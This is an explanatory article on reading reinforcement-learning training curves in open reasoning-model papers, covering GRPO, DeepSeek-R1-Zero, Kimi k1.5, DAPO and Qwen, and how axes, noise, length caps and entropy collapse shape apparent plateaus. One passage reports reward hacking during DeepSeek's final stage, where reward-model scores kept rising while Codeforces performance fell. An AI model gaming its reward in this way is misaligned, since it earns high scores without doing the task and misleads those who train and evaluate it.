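# The shape of reinforcement learning training curves in open reasoning model papers

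## What an RL training curve plots and how its shape can mislead

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Since January 2025, several laboratories have described training such models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model samples answers to math or programming problems, a rule or program checks them, and training updates the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The laboratories' papers usually include a training curve, which plots a quantity such as accuracy or answer length against the amount of training. The best-known example is the curve for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

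Outside readers study these curves to learn whether more reinforcement learning (RL) would keep improving models, but a curve's shape can mislead anyone deciding whether to try a bigger run. How steep a curve looks depends a good deal on its axes, and some causes of a flat stretch have little to do with the limits of RL.

### The training loop

Each iteration of the loop starts with a batch of questions that have known answers. The model samples a group of answers to each question, commonly 16. Each sampled answer, together with its written reasoning, is called a rollout. A checker then scores each rollout by comparing the final answer with the known one for a mathematics problem, or by running the code against test cases for a programming problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 for a wrong one, and added a separate reward for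 putting the reasoning inside prescribed tags.

The marks have to become a direction for the update. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does this by comparing each answer with the others in its group:

advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With 12 right answers, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have a larger effect per answer than common ones. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Its size is limited by a clip on how much the probabilities can change at once and a penalty for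 drifting from a reference copy of the model. An older method, PPO, used a second network, the critic, to predict an answer's reward. GRPO drops the critic and uses the group's mean reward instead, which reduces the computing resources needed for training, as Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*.

If all 16 answers to a question get the same reward, that reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The question then contributes nothing to the update, though it used as much compute as any other.

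### What the axes hold

The training reward is the average score on the training questions. It comes directly from the training loop, so it takes little extra work to plot, but it is easy to misread. If the reward includes a bonus for format, the curve can rise just because the model has learned to use the tags. Some recipes also drop questions that have become easy, which changes the set of questions being averaged.

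Test accuracy avoids this by using questions outside the training set. Most of these papers use AIME, a US school mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and usually its 30 problems from 2024. The standard score is pass@1, the share of single sampled answers that are correct. For one problem with k samples it is

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

where each p is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one; the benchmark score averages this over the problems. *DeepSeek-R1* uses 64 samples for its final AIME results. Some plots add a majority vote, which takes the commonest answer among, say, 16 samples and marks only that. The two lines can behave quite differently. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and scatters its errors over many wrong numbers, the problem adds 0.4 to pass@1, while the vote will nearly always come out right. Further training might lift the 40% to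 90% and leave the vote where it was.

AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and AIME curves are jumpy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. Averaging ten runs sharply reduced the spread on AIME. Some noise remains after moderate averaging. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) repeated an eight-sample AIME evaluation 16 times and got a mean of 27.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. A two-point fluctuation on a curve with few samples per problem therefore means very little. Taking more samples reduces this noise, but the test still has only 30 problems.

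A bigger held-out set gives a smoother line. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set aside 1,000 questions from their training collection and sampled 16 answers to each, every 100 steps. Because these questions resemble the training data, they measure something narrower than a separate benchmark does. In the paper's runs with small batches, benchmark scores stagnated early while the held-out score kept improving, so either plot alone would have given the wrong idea of the other.

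Papers often plot response length separately, as the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. Growing length is a weak sign of growing skill, although many readers inferred growing skill from DeepSeek's rising length curve. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that answers got shorter during RL on two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. The models' early answers were long, sometimes repetitive, and could use up the token budget before reaching a result, so shorter answers may have helped the models finish.

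The horizontal axis usually counts training steps, which are a poor unit because their size varies between papers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a step is one weight update from 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 questions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 8,192 answers per step, 16 times as many, and made several updates from them.

Even within a single run, steps take different amounts of compute and time, which a plot against steps does not show. The number of tokens in a step is roughly questions × answers per question × answer length, so steps grow as answers do. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on a 32-billion-parameter model in which the mean answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps. If that growth had been linear, the second half of the steps would have produced about 70% of all the tokens. The true imbalance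 in compute is larger, because attention also takes more compute per token as answers get longer. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports that training compute grows quadratically with rollout length. Most of the training time goes to sampling, which took 84% to 91% of the total in the runs of He and colleagues with a cap of 16,000 tokens per answer, and over 95% with a cap of 32,000 or more. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements from roughly 70% to over 90%.

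GPU hours, the running time summed over all the chips, come closer to measuring cost, but a curve plotted against them reflects the system's efficiency as well as the model's learning. He et al. found that chips in existing systems stood idle more than 46% of the time, much of it waiting for the longest answer in a batch. Reducing that wait makes the curve steeper, even though the model learns no more from each answer. GPU hours are also hard to compare across chip generations, which do different amounts of work in an hour.

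### Three formulas and a worked example

Researchers usually fit this kind of data with one of three formulas, where R is the score and C is the compute used so far.

- Log-linear growth: R = a + b log C
- Power-law approach to a ceiling: R = A − D/C^B
- Sigmoid: R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

With logarithms to base 10, log-linear growth adds b points for every tenfold increase in compute. It has no upper limit, so it cannot continue forever on a percentage scale. The power law has a ceiling, A, and each tenfold increase in compute divides the remaining gap by 10^B. The sigmoid starts from R0 and also levels off at A. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. The sigmoid looks S-shaped when the compute axis is logarithmic.

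At high compute the sigmoid turns into the power law, as Khatri and colleagues show. Once C is far above Cmid, the term (Cmid/C)^B is small, and 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x for small x. So

R ≈ R0 + (A − R0)(1 − (Cmid/C)^B) = A − D/C^B, with D = (A − R0) × Cmid^B

In an invented example, a log-linear curve follows 20 + 15 log₁₀ C, and a sigmoid has R0 = 20, A = 80, Cmid = 100 and B = 0.5. The matching power law has D = 60 × 10 = 600.

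| Compute C | Log-linear | Sigmoid | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 34.4 | −109.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 65.6 | 61.0 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 74.5 | 74.0 |
| 100,000 | 95 | 78.2 | 78.1 |

The power law gives meaningless values at the low end but is nearly exact at the high end. Between C = 10 and C = 1,000, the log-linear curve and the sigmoid stay within one point of each other, less than a third of one AIME problem. They agree because a sigmoid is almost straight near its midpoint on a logarithmic axis. This one rises 17.3 points per tenfold increase in C at its midpoint and more slowly on either side, so a straight line rising 15 points per tenfold increase fits it well.

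A laboratory that stopped at C = 1,000 could not tell from its data whether it was on the log-linear curve or the sigmoid, because both would fit the points very well. Even at C = 10,000 the curves differ by only 5.5 points, which a noisy test might hide. At C = 100,000 the log-linear curve reaches 95% and the sigmoid 78%. Only the sigmoid has a ceiling, and the log-linear curve would pass 100% at about C = 215,000. Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas to their own runs and also found that the two were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about a ceiling unless the run goes well past the sigmoid's midpoint.

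The choice of scale can also create an apparent plateau. Suppose every step uses one unit of compute and the score follows the log-linear curve exactly. On a linear axis of 10,000 steps, the score reaches 65 in the first tenth of the plot and then gains only 15 more points over the rest. The last 1,000 steps add 0.7 points. Most people would say that this run had levelled off, but it is still following the same curve, and the next tenfold increase in compute will add another 15 points.

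Answers that grow longer during training distort the picture in the opposite direction, making the run look more productive than it is. If the compute per step rises in proportion to the step number, total compute rises with the square of the step number, so a curve that gains 15 points per tenfold increase in compute gains 30 per tenfold increase in steps.

### Why a curve goes flat

If the score stops rising even though the axis is logarithmic, the compute is counted accurately and the noise is small, the curve has reached a plateau. The word "plateau" should not imply a cause.

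A training curve may flatten simply because the model is near the test's maximum score. A model that scores 95% on AIME has only one or two problems left to gain, however much it improves elsewhere. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, note that frontier models already score near the ceiling on AIME and on MATH, an easier collection. A harder test would show whether this is the cause.

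The length cap, the maximum number of tokens an answer may have in training, may also affect the curve's shape. A model that needs 20,000 tokens for a hard problem cannot earn the reward under a cap of 16,000. Khatri and colleagues found that, at their standard batch size, training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of answers hit the cap. Raising the cap from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling of their fitted curve from 0.61 to 0.645, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gain is modest but larger than the margin of 0.02 they allow for such estimates. The share of truncated answers would help identify this effect, but a plot of accuracy alone does not show it.

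Training can also stall when the model gets nearly all of its questions right. With a reward of 1 or 0, the standard deviation of the reward on a question is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of getting it right, and the strength of the learning signal scales with it. The standard deviation falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.22 at p = 0.95, and goes to zero as p approaches 1. At p = 0.95, a group of 16 answers is all correct 44% of the time, and such a group yields no update. Questions far too hard for the model have the same problem, because the answers in a group tend to be all wrong. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) cites diagnostic work in which this loss of advantage strongly predicted stagnation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, partly attributes to it the stalling of a search agent around step 2,000 when the reward was for correctness alone.

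Kim and colleagues tested this cause directly. They took a small model that already solved 82.6% of the 7,500 MATH training questions and trained it further on the whole set. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 40.6 to 40.9. The same training on 2,147 new questions of medium difficulty raised the average to 44.0. Training on the old questions raised it to 44.5 when the model had to continue from the opening of one of its own rare failed solutions. The model could still improve, but it had stopped learning from the original questions when it answered them from the start. Although the experiment covers only one small model, it is clear evidence that a training curve can flatten before a model reaches its limit.

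Several teams observed in 2025 that entropy collapse, a fast fall in the variety of a model's outputs, can also leave the model with too little to learn from. Each update makes rewarded answers more likely, so samples become more alike and stop including approaches the model has not yet tried. Falling entropy alone is weak evidence of this problem, though, because Khatri and colleagues saw it in all their runs, including those that kept improving.

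The remaining case is true saturation, where more compute with the same recipe would not raise the ceiling. A different recipe still might. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with no change to the questions or the size of the model. Someone who had seen only the lower curve might well have taken 0.52 for the limit of RL on that model, even though much of the shortfall came from rounding error.

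## January 2025: the curves of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero and a second reasoning model, R1, with a paper on how it trained them. In the same month Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar effort in *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025). Both papers show accuracy and answer length rising together, and both attribute much of the improvement in accuracy to the longer answers.

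### R1-Zero and its length cap

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model it had pretrained on text but not yet tuned to follow instructions or reason at length. The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic.

The main figure of *DeepSeek-R1* has two panels, both plotted against training steps. In the first, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rises from 15.6% to 77.9%. In the second, the average response length on the training set climbs throughout the run. The figure does not show how long the AIME answers were.

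The R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 updates of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek sampled the answers in 650 rounds of 8,192 and made 16 updates from each round before sampling again with the new weights. GRPO penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version of the trained model every 400 updates. If the reference had stayed fixed, the penalty would have grown as the model moved away from its starting point, and that alone might have flattened the curve.

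The most important detail for reading R1-Zero's curve is that DeepSeek raised the limit on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200. The paper reports that accuracy and response length both jumped at that point.

Some answers may have run into the first cap, although Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* put the average at about 8,000 tokens by the end of training, a quarter of the cap. On 366 problems from 2024 competitions, the finished R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. Those figures come from a smoothed curve, so individual answers could be much longer.

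Raising the cap can improve accuracy in two ways. The model can finish some answers that the old limit would have cut off, and some of those are right, which raises accuracy before any further learning. These new successes then earn rewards, so later updates make long answers of that kind more likely. How much each effect contributed on AIME depends on the cap used in the AIME tests. If that cap rose with the training cap, part of the jump came from letting the model finish. If it stayed at 32,768 tokens, the limit DeepSeek gives for its benchmark scores, the model must have improved within the old limit.

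DeepSeek made the change mid-run and reports no second run that continued under the old cap, so the figure does not show what the last 2,200 updates would have achieved without the change.

### What readers saw in January

The first version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper gave R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0%. Epoch AI read its curves as ending at about step 8,000, just before the cap on the length of training answers changed. The paper described a "steady and consistent enhancement in performance" but did not give the cap or the number of answers per step.

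Readers had to guess how many answers DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated at each training step. Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, the batch size from DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that this was the biggest uncertainty in its calculation. Each step actually used 512 answers, 128 times fewer than Epoch AI assumed. The January curve therefore took about 4 million answers in total, while Epoch AI's assumption implied more than 500 million.

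The January curve was also a poor basis for a forecast, because readers could have seen it as levelling off near 71% or as still rising. The revised curve ends 6.9 points higher, about two AIME problems, so 71% was not the model's limit. The original recipe might not have passed 71%, however, because the extra steps came with a doubled cap on response length.

The January text also described the growth in answer length as "not the result of external adjustments". This may be accurate for the first 8,000 steps, but the jump at step 8,200 followed directly from an external adjustment. Other choices by the team probably affected length too. The revised paper explains that PPO usually applies its drift penalty at every token, so longer answers incur a larger penalty, which may stop answers from growing. GRPO puts the penalty elsewhere in the calculation. The starting model may also matter. Interconnects'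 *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* suggested that length could grow more strongly from a base model, because a model already tuned to follow instructions would first have to unlearn its usual answer length.

### Easy problems, hard problems and the word "wait"

The paper's supplement splits R1-Zero's progress by difficulty, using 500 problems from the MATH collection. On levels 1 to 3, accuracy quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. On level 4 it rose from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5, the hardest, from about 55% to 90%. The easy problems alone would have shown an early plateau while the model was still making large gains on the hard ones. Accuracy on the easy problems had little room left to rise. Level 1 has only 43 problems, and at 95% to 97% the model was missing one or two of them.

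DeepSeek also counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training, which DeepSeek takes as a sign that RL plays a key role in producing long reasoning. But a raw count is weak evidence of a change in style. R1-Zero's answers grew several times longer, so the count would have risen substantially even if the rate per token had stayed the same.

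The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek infers that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages. But the spikes come so close to the increase in the response length cap that the higher limit could account for many of them.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. The table shows the scores after each stage on AIME 2024 and on the medium and hard programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench.

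| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME | Code, medium | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 | 58.8 | 17.1 |
| R1 Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of long solutions | 59.0 | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus RL on reasoning questions | 74.0 | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| R1 Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus RL on reasoning and general questions | 79.8 | 83.5 | 34.4 |

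These rows do not form a training curve, because Dev1 and Dev3 each start again from the base model. Dev1 was trained on R1-Zero's correct answers, which DeepSeek had rewritten to be readable, and most of Dev3's training examples were correct answers sampled after the RL stage that produced Dev2. Much of what earlier models had learned through RL therefore passed to later ones by imitation. Only Dev2 and R1 were produced by applying RL to the model in the row above. Dev2 scored 15.0 points higher than Dev1 on AIME, and R1 scored 1.7 points higher than Dev3, a difference of about half a problem.

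DeepSeek calls the final gains in mathematics and code marginal, and explains that earlier stages had already included substantial RL on reasoning. That is plausible, since Dev3 already reflected that training. But the last stage was also short, at 1,700 steps, and much of its purpose was to make the model more helpful and less harmful. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that RL could not have improved mathematics further.

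The size of the gain also depends on the measure. With a majority vote over 64 samples, the January R1-Zero and the final R1 both score 86.7%, or 26 problems out of 30. On pass@1, R1 scores almost nine points higher, at 79.8% compared with 71.0% for R1-Zero.

DeepSeek had a separate reason to keep part of the last stage brief. Many general questions have no answer that a rule can check, so the team scored them with reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. It used these only in the final 400 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, where a model earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In an example plotted in the supplement, the reward from the helpfulness reward model keeps rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls. A plot of the reward alone would have looked like a successful run.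 Because the problem lay in the reward model, the example doesn't show a limit on RL with answers that a program can check.

### Kimi k1.5's curves

Before RL, Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi k1.5 on general instructions and then on a small set of long solutions that included planning, checking and changes of approach. The model could therefore already reason at length when RL began. Moonshot's algorithm resembles GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation. For mathematics, another model judged whether an answer matched the reference, and in spot checks it was right about 98.5% of the time.

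The main training figure in the Kimi k1.5 report plots accuracy and response length over about 150 iterations, on eleven test sets and their total. Both rise, and the authors note that length grows faster on the harder tests. They conclude that the model learns to write more elaborate solutions for complex problems.

According to the caption, these curves come from an internal model much smaller than Kimi k1.5, so none of them ends at the full model's published AIME score of 77.5%. The figure's AIME axis runs only to about 50%. The iterations also cannot be compared with DeepSeek's steps, because each iteration is a whole round of sampling followed by training on the results.

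Moonshot also ran two shorter comparisons to test parts of its recipe. In the first, it trained on a mix of easy and hard problems for 24 iterations and then on hard problems alone. This run did better than one that kept the mix throughout, as one would expect if the model learns little from questions it always gets right. In the second, Moonshot compared its method with ReST, which trains a model to imitate its own best answers but does not make wrong answers less likely. Moonshot's method reached higher accuracy from the same number of samples. Both comparisons show faster learning, but the first ends at about iteration 40 and the second at about step 50, so the slower runs might still have caught up.

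Moonshot also chose questions in proportion to the model's failure rate. A question the model gets right 20% of the time comes up eight times as often as one it gets right 90% of the time. This focuses training on questions the model has more to learn from, but it also makes the average training question harder as the model improves, so the training reward can stay flat while the model gets better.

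### The 128k context and the length penalty

The Kimi k1.5 report calls context length, the number of tokens a model can handle at once, a key dimension for scaling RL. Moonshot's final run allowed 128k tokens, about twice R1-Zero's second cap.

Training at that length is slow, because one very long answer can hold up a whole batch. Moonshot's solution was the partial rollout, which gives each answer a fixed budget of tokens per iteration. If an answer is unfinished when the budget runs out, the system stores it and continues it in the next iteration, after the weights have changed. Short answers can finish in the meantime, and the system does not have to regenerate the stored part. The drawback is that different versions of the model write different parts of the same answer. The system also stops answers that have begun to repeat themselves.

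There is little evidence that the 128k cap helped. The Kimi k1.5 report states that the final run "observes continued improvement on hard reasoning benchmarks", but none of its curves is labeled as that run, and no comparison changes only the cap. R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200 supports Moonshot's claim better than Moonshot's own figures do, because the cap changed within a single run. In later experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a longer cap modestly raised the fitted ceiling, which also supports the claim.

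While it raised the limit on length, Moonshot also added a reward for being brief. The team had seen answers grow sharply during RL, and although it credits this growth with better performance, it wanted to reduce the cost. For each question, the penalty compares an answer with the shortest and longest of the sampled answers:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct answer receives λ. A wrong answer receives λ if λ is negative and zero otherwise, so it never earns a bonus for being short. Suppose the answers to one question range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. A correct answer gets +0.5 at 2,000 tokens, 0 at 6,000 and −0.5 at 10,000. A wrong one gets 0 at 2,000 tokens and −0.5 at 10,000. Moonshot multiplies this length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. The length reward depends on how long an answer is relative to the others, so if every answer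 became half as long, the rewards would stay the same and the pressure to shorten would continue.

In early experiments, the length penalty slowed the first phase of training. Moonshot therefore proposed starting without it and then applying it at constant strength for the rest of the run. Answer length can then grow freely at first and level off or fall once the penalty begins. A bend in the length curve may therefore result only from the change in reward, even if the model could still have gained from longer answers.

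### Length against accuracy

Moonshot plotted accuracy against average response length and fitted straight lines. Accuracy rises by 3.4 points on AIME and 1.4 points on MATH-500 for every extra 1,000 tokens. Moonshot states in the figure's title that performance increases with response length. If the points are successive versions of a model in training, though, later versions will write longer responses and score higher whatever the cause. Plotting accuracy against anything else that grew steadily during the run would then give a similar line.

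A second plot does use successive versions of two models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data. On AIME, the smaller model gains 5.9 points for each additional 1,000 tokens of average response length, and the larger one gains 8.1. The smaller model can match the larger by writing more, which might make it the better choice on a tight budget. The authors also conclude that longer contexts give a larger model a higher upper bound. But the AIME plot covers average lengths of only about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and shows no upper bound for either model. On MATH-500, the smaller model has the steeper line.

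DeepSeek's early failures are better evidence that length alone does not raise accuracy. Before R1-Zero, the team tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one. Both models' answers also grew longer, but they became repetitive, and the AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. A small model could still improve with RL. Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, reached 22.3% on AIME after about 10,000 updates, while the version tuned in the ordinary way scored 7.9%. How much a model gains from longer answers seems to depend on what it could do before RL began.

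Within a single finished model, longer answers can even be less accurate than shorter ones. This is true of R1 across problems, because it writes its longest answers for the hardest problems, which it gets right least often.

High accuracy is also possible with fairly short answers. Moonshot further trained a model that had finished ordinary RL, using the length penalty and a much lower cap on answer length. The resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens. The full long-answer model scored 77.5%, and both papers report 9.3% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training.

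Spending more tokens on separate attempts helps much less. A majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek argues that separate attempts cannot build on one another, while a model writing a single long answer can return to a mistake and correct it. The comparison is between two very different models, so it cannot isolate this effect, but Moonshot describes how RL could produce it. The reward depends on the final answer, so a solution that makes an error and corrects it gets the same reward for correctness as one with no errors. Training can then favor checking and backtracking, which take up tokens. On this account, longer answers are mostly a by-product of checking and backtracking, and a tight length limit does harm by leaving too few tokens for them. This would explain why a higher limit helped R1-Zero at step 8,200, while longer answers did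 not help the small models that filled them with repetition.

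## March to May 2025: DAPO and the Qwen reports

DeepSeek also applied its RL method to a much smaller open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and reached 47 points on AIME 2024. In March 2025 a team led by ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) that its attempt to reproduce that result with plain GRPO reached only 30. The team blamed entropy collapse, noisy rewards and unstable training, and its revised recipe reached 50 from the same base model. The base model therefore cannot explain the low score, but anyone who saw only the first run's curve could easily have taken 30 for the limit of RL on Qwen2.5-32B.

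### From 30 points to 50

The team added five changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. Each score is the average of 32 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + leave out cut-off answers | 36 | 6 |
| + looser upper clip | 38 | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 | 1 |
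| + replace questions with uniform results | 50 | 8 |

Plain GRPO penalized every answer that reached the length cap, even if its reasoning had been sound. Leaving these answers out of the update made training steadier and raised the score by 6 points.

The gradual penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480, where the system cuts the answer off. A correct answer earns +1 before the penalty, so one of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. Like Moonshot's length penalty, this can flatten the length curve of a model that could still have used more tokens.

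Token weighting also affects length. GRPO averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. This means the model learns less from long correct solutions, and training does too little to discourage long stretches of gibberish or repetition. The team saw an unhealthy rise in length and entropy as a result. Giving every token equal weight added only 1 point, but the team reports steadier training and healthier growth in length. Part of the rise in a GRPO length curve may therefore be padding.

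DAPO's biggest gain came from replacing questions whose 16 answers all got the same reward, because they provide no training signal in GRPO. The share of questions with 16 correct answers kept growing during training, so fewer questions in each batch contributed to the update. DAPO keeps sampling until it has a full batch of 512 questions that each have both correct and incorrect answers.

The smaller gains are hard to tell from noise. In the repeated eight-sample AIME test described earlier, scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Four times as many samples would halve that to about 1 point, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The paper also gives only one score per recipe, and a second training run might have produced a different one. The order of the changes also matters, since replacing questions might have added more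 or less than 8 points if the team had tried it first.

### Entropy collapse and the clip

DAPO reports that the model's entropy fell quickly in early runs. The 16 answers sampled for some questions became nearly identical, so they tended to earn the same reward and the model learned little from them.

Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to GRPO's clip. With the usual bound of 0.2, GRPO stops pushing a rewarded token upward once its probability has grown by 20% since the model sampled the answer. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the clip doesn't constrain it. As a result, common tokens can become nearly certain while rare ones barely grow. DAPO raises the upper bound to 0.28, which lets the token at 0.01 reach 0.0128.

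This small difference compounds because the reference probability resets with each new round of sampling. A token pushed to its bound every round would need 22 rounds to go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 under the old upper bound and 16 under the new one. DAPO leaves the lower bound at 0.2, since a looser one would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens down to zero.

The paper plots entropy and AIME accuracy with and without the looser clip, and entropy stays higher with it. Because the team changed only that setting, the comparison is better evidence that entropy collapse limits a run's progress than a plot in which entropy and progress decline together. But the looser clip accounted for only 2 of the 20 points gained. Unless the order of the changes hid a larger effect, entropy collapse explains only a small part of the failed run's plateau.

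The team found that a slow rise in entropy went with better performance, but very high entropy often came with gibberish and repetition. A looser clip does not protect every model. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a GRPO baseline with a raised upper bound failed on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks.

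### Length, reward and the step count

Yu and colleagues report that response length can stagnate or even fall for considerable periods during DAPO training, so they judge a run's health from length and validation accuracy together.

DAPO reports that training reward rose steadily in most experiments, whatever the settings. The final reward often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems, so a rising reward curve is poor evidence that a model is still getting better at new problems. The paper attributes this weak correlation to overfitting. The training set has about 17,000 questions and each round uses 512, so a run gets through the whole set in about 33 rounds, or sooner when it discards questions.

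The DAPO paper's main figure plots AIME accuracy against weight updates, and accuracy climbs from near 0 to 50%. Yu and colleagues stress that DAPO beat DeepSeek's 47% with half the training steps. The 3-point lead amounts to less than one AIME problem. The step comparison was also hard to interpret in March 2025, because the first version of DeepSeek's paper gave no batch size.

DAPO used 512 answers per update, the same number DeepSeek later reported for R1-Zero. If DeepSeek's run on Qwen2.5-32B also used 512, DAPO trained on about half as many answers. But DAPO also generated answers that it discarded, and the step count doesn't include them. If it discarded half of the questions it sampled, it generated as many answers as DeepSeek did in twice the steps.

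The team argues that the extra sampling added little time because the longest answers largely determine how long a round takes. In its own comparison, the run with replacement reached the same score sooner. This supports the claim about running time on one system, but generating the extra tokens still takes compute. The step count also doesn't account for differences in answer length or training questions.

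### Plain GRPO on DAPO's questions

In a run from October 2026, reported in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO's questions with plain GRPO. Each step used 128 questions with 8 answers each, and the team did not replace questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong. Training accuracy rose from 0.071 at the first step to 0.413 at step 50, and reached a plateau between 0.50 and 0.54 after about 150 steps.

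This plateau remains when steps are plotted on a logarithmic scale. Between steps 1 and 50, accuracy rose by about 20 points per tenfold increase in steps. At that rate, it would have reached 0.51 at step 150, close to the actual value, and 0.61 at step 460, where the actual value was 0.503. The plateau would also remain if accuracy were plotted against compute, because the median answer grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens during the run, so later steps used more compute.

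The cap on response length during training is one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues give an 8,192-token limit for their tests but list none for training, and they leave unlisted settings at their software's defaults. The training cap probably cut off few responses late in the run, because the share without a valid final answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%, and a cut-off response would usually lack one. The cap may still have taught the model to keep its responses short.

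Questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong are another candidate, but average accuracy doesn't show how many there were. If the model had a 50% chance on every question, only one in 128 groups of eight answers would be all right or all wrong, on average. If it always solved half of the questions and never solved the rest, average accuracy would still be 50%, but no question would contribute to the update.

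The plateau may also hide slow progress, because with only 128 questions per step, chance could shift the average by up to about 4 points in either direction. Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out questions from DAPO's collection, which came at step 460, about 300 steps after the plateau began. The model may have kept improving on new questions, although the highest of many noisy scores can also come late by chance.

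On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model's answers to these problems averaged 6,504 tokens, so the 8,192-token test limit may have lowered its score. The run is not a valid test of DAPO's changes because it used a much smaller model, fewer answers per question and a different measure of progress.

### QwQ-32B and Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen team published less about the training of its own reasoning models. Qwen's *QwQ-32B* (2025), posted in March, announced a 32-billion-parameter model. The team started from a model already fine-tuned for reasoning and applied RL to mathematics and code, using a checker for the answers and test cases for the programs. Qwen writes that performance in both "shows continuous improvement" as training proceeds. The post's text compares the finished model with others on benchmarks but gives no training curve, intermediate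 scores or number of steps. In its press release, Alibaba (2025) credits the model's gains to "continuous RL scaling", again without a curve. Both statements are consistent with either steady gains or gains that shrank to almost nothing by the end.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, May 2025) reports that the team's largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME 2024 over 170 steps of GRPO on 3,995 questions. The team chose questions that were hard but learnable, and kept entropy level or rising steadily. It reports consistent improvement in training reward and validation performance over a single run, with no manual changes to the settings. Steady gains under controlled entropy fit DAPO's account of entropy collapse, but the report includes no run without entropy control.

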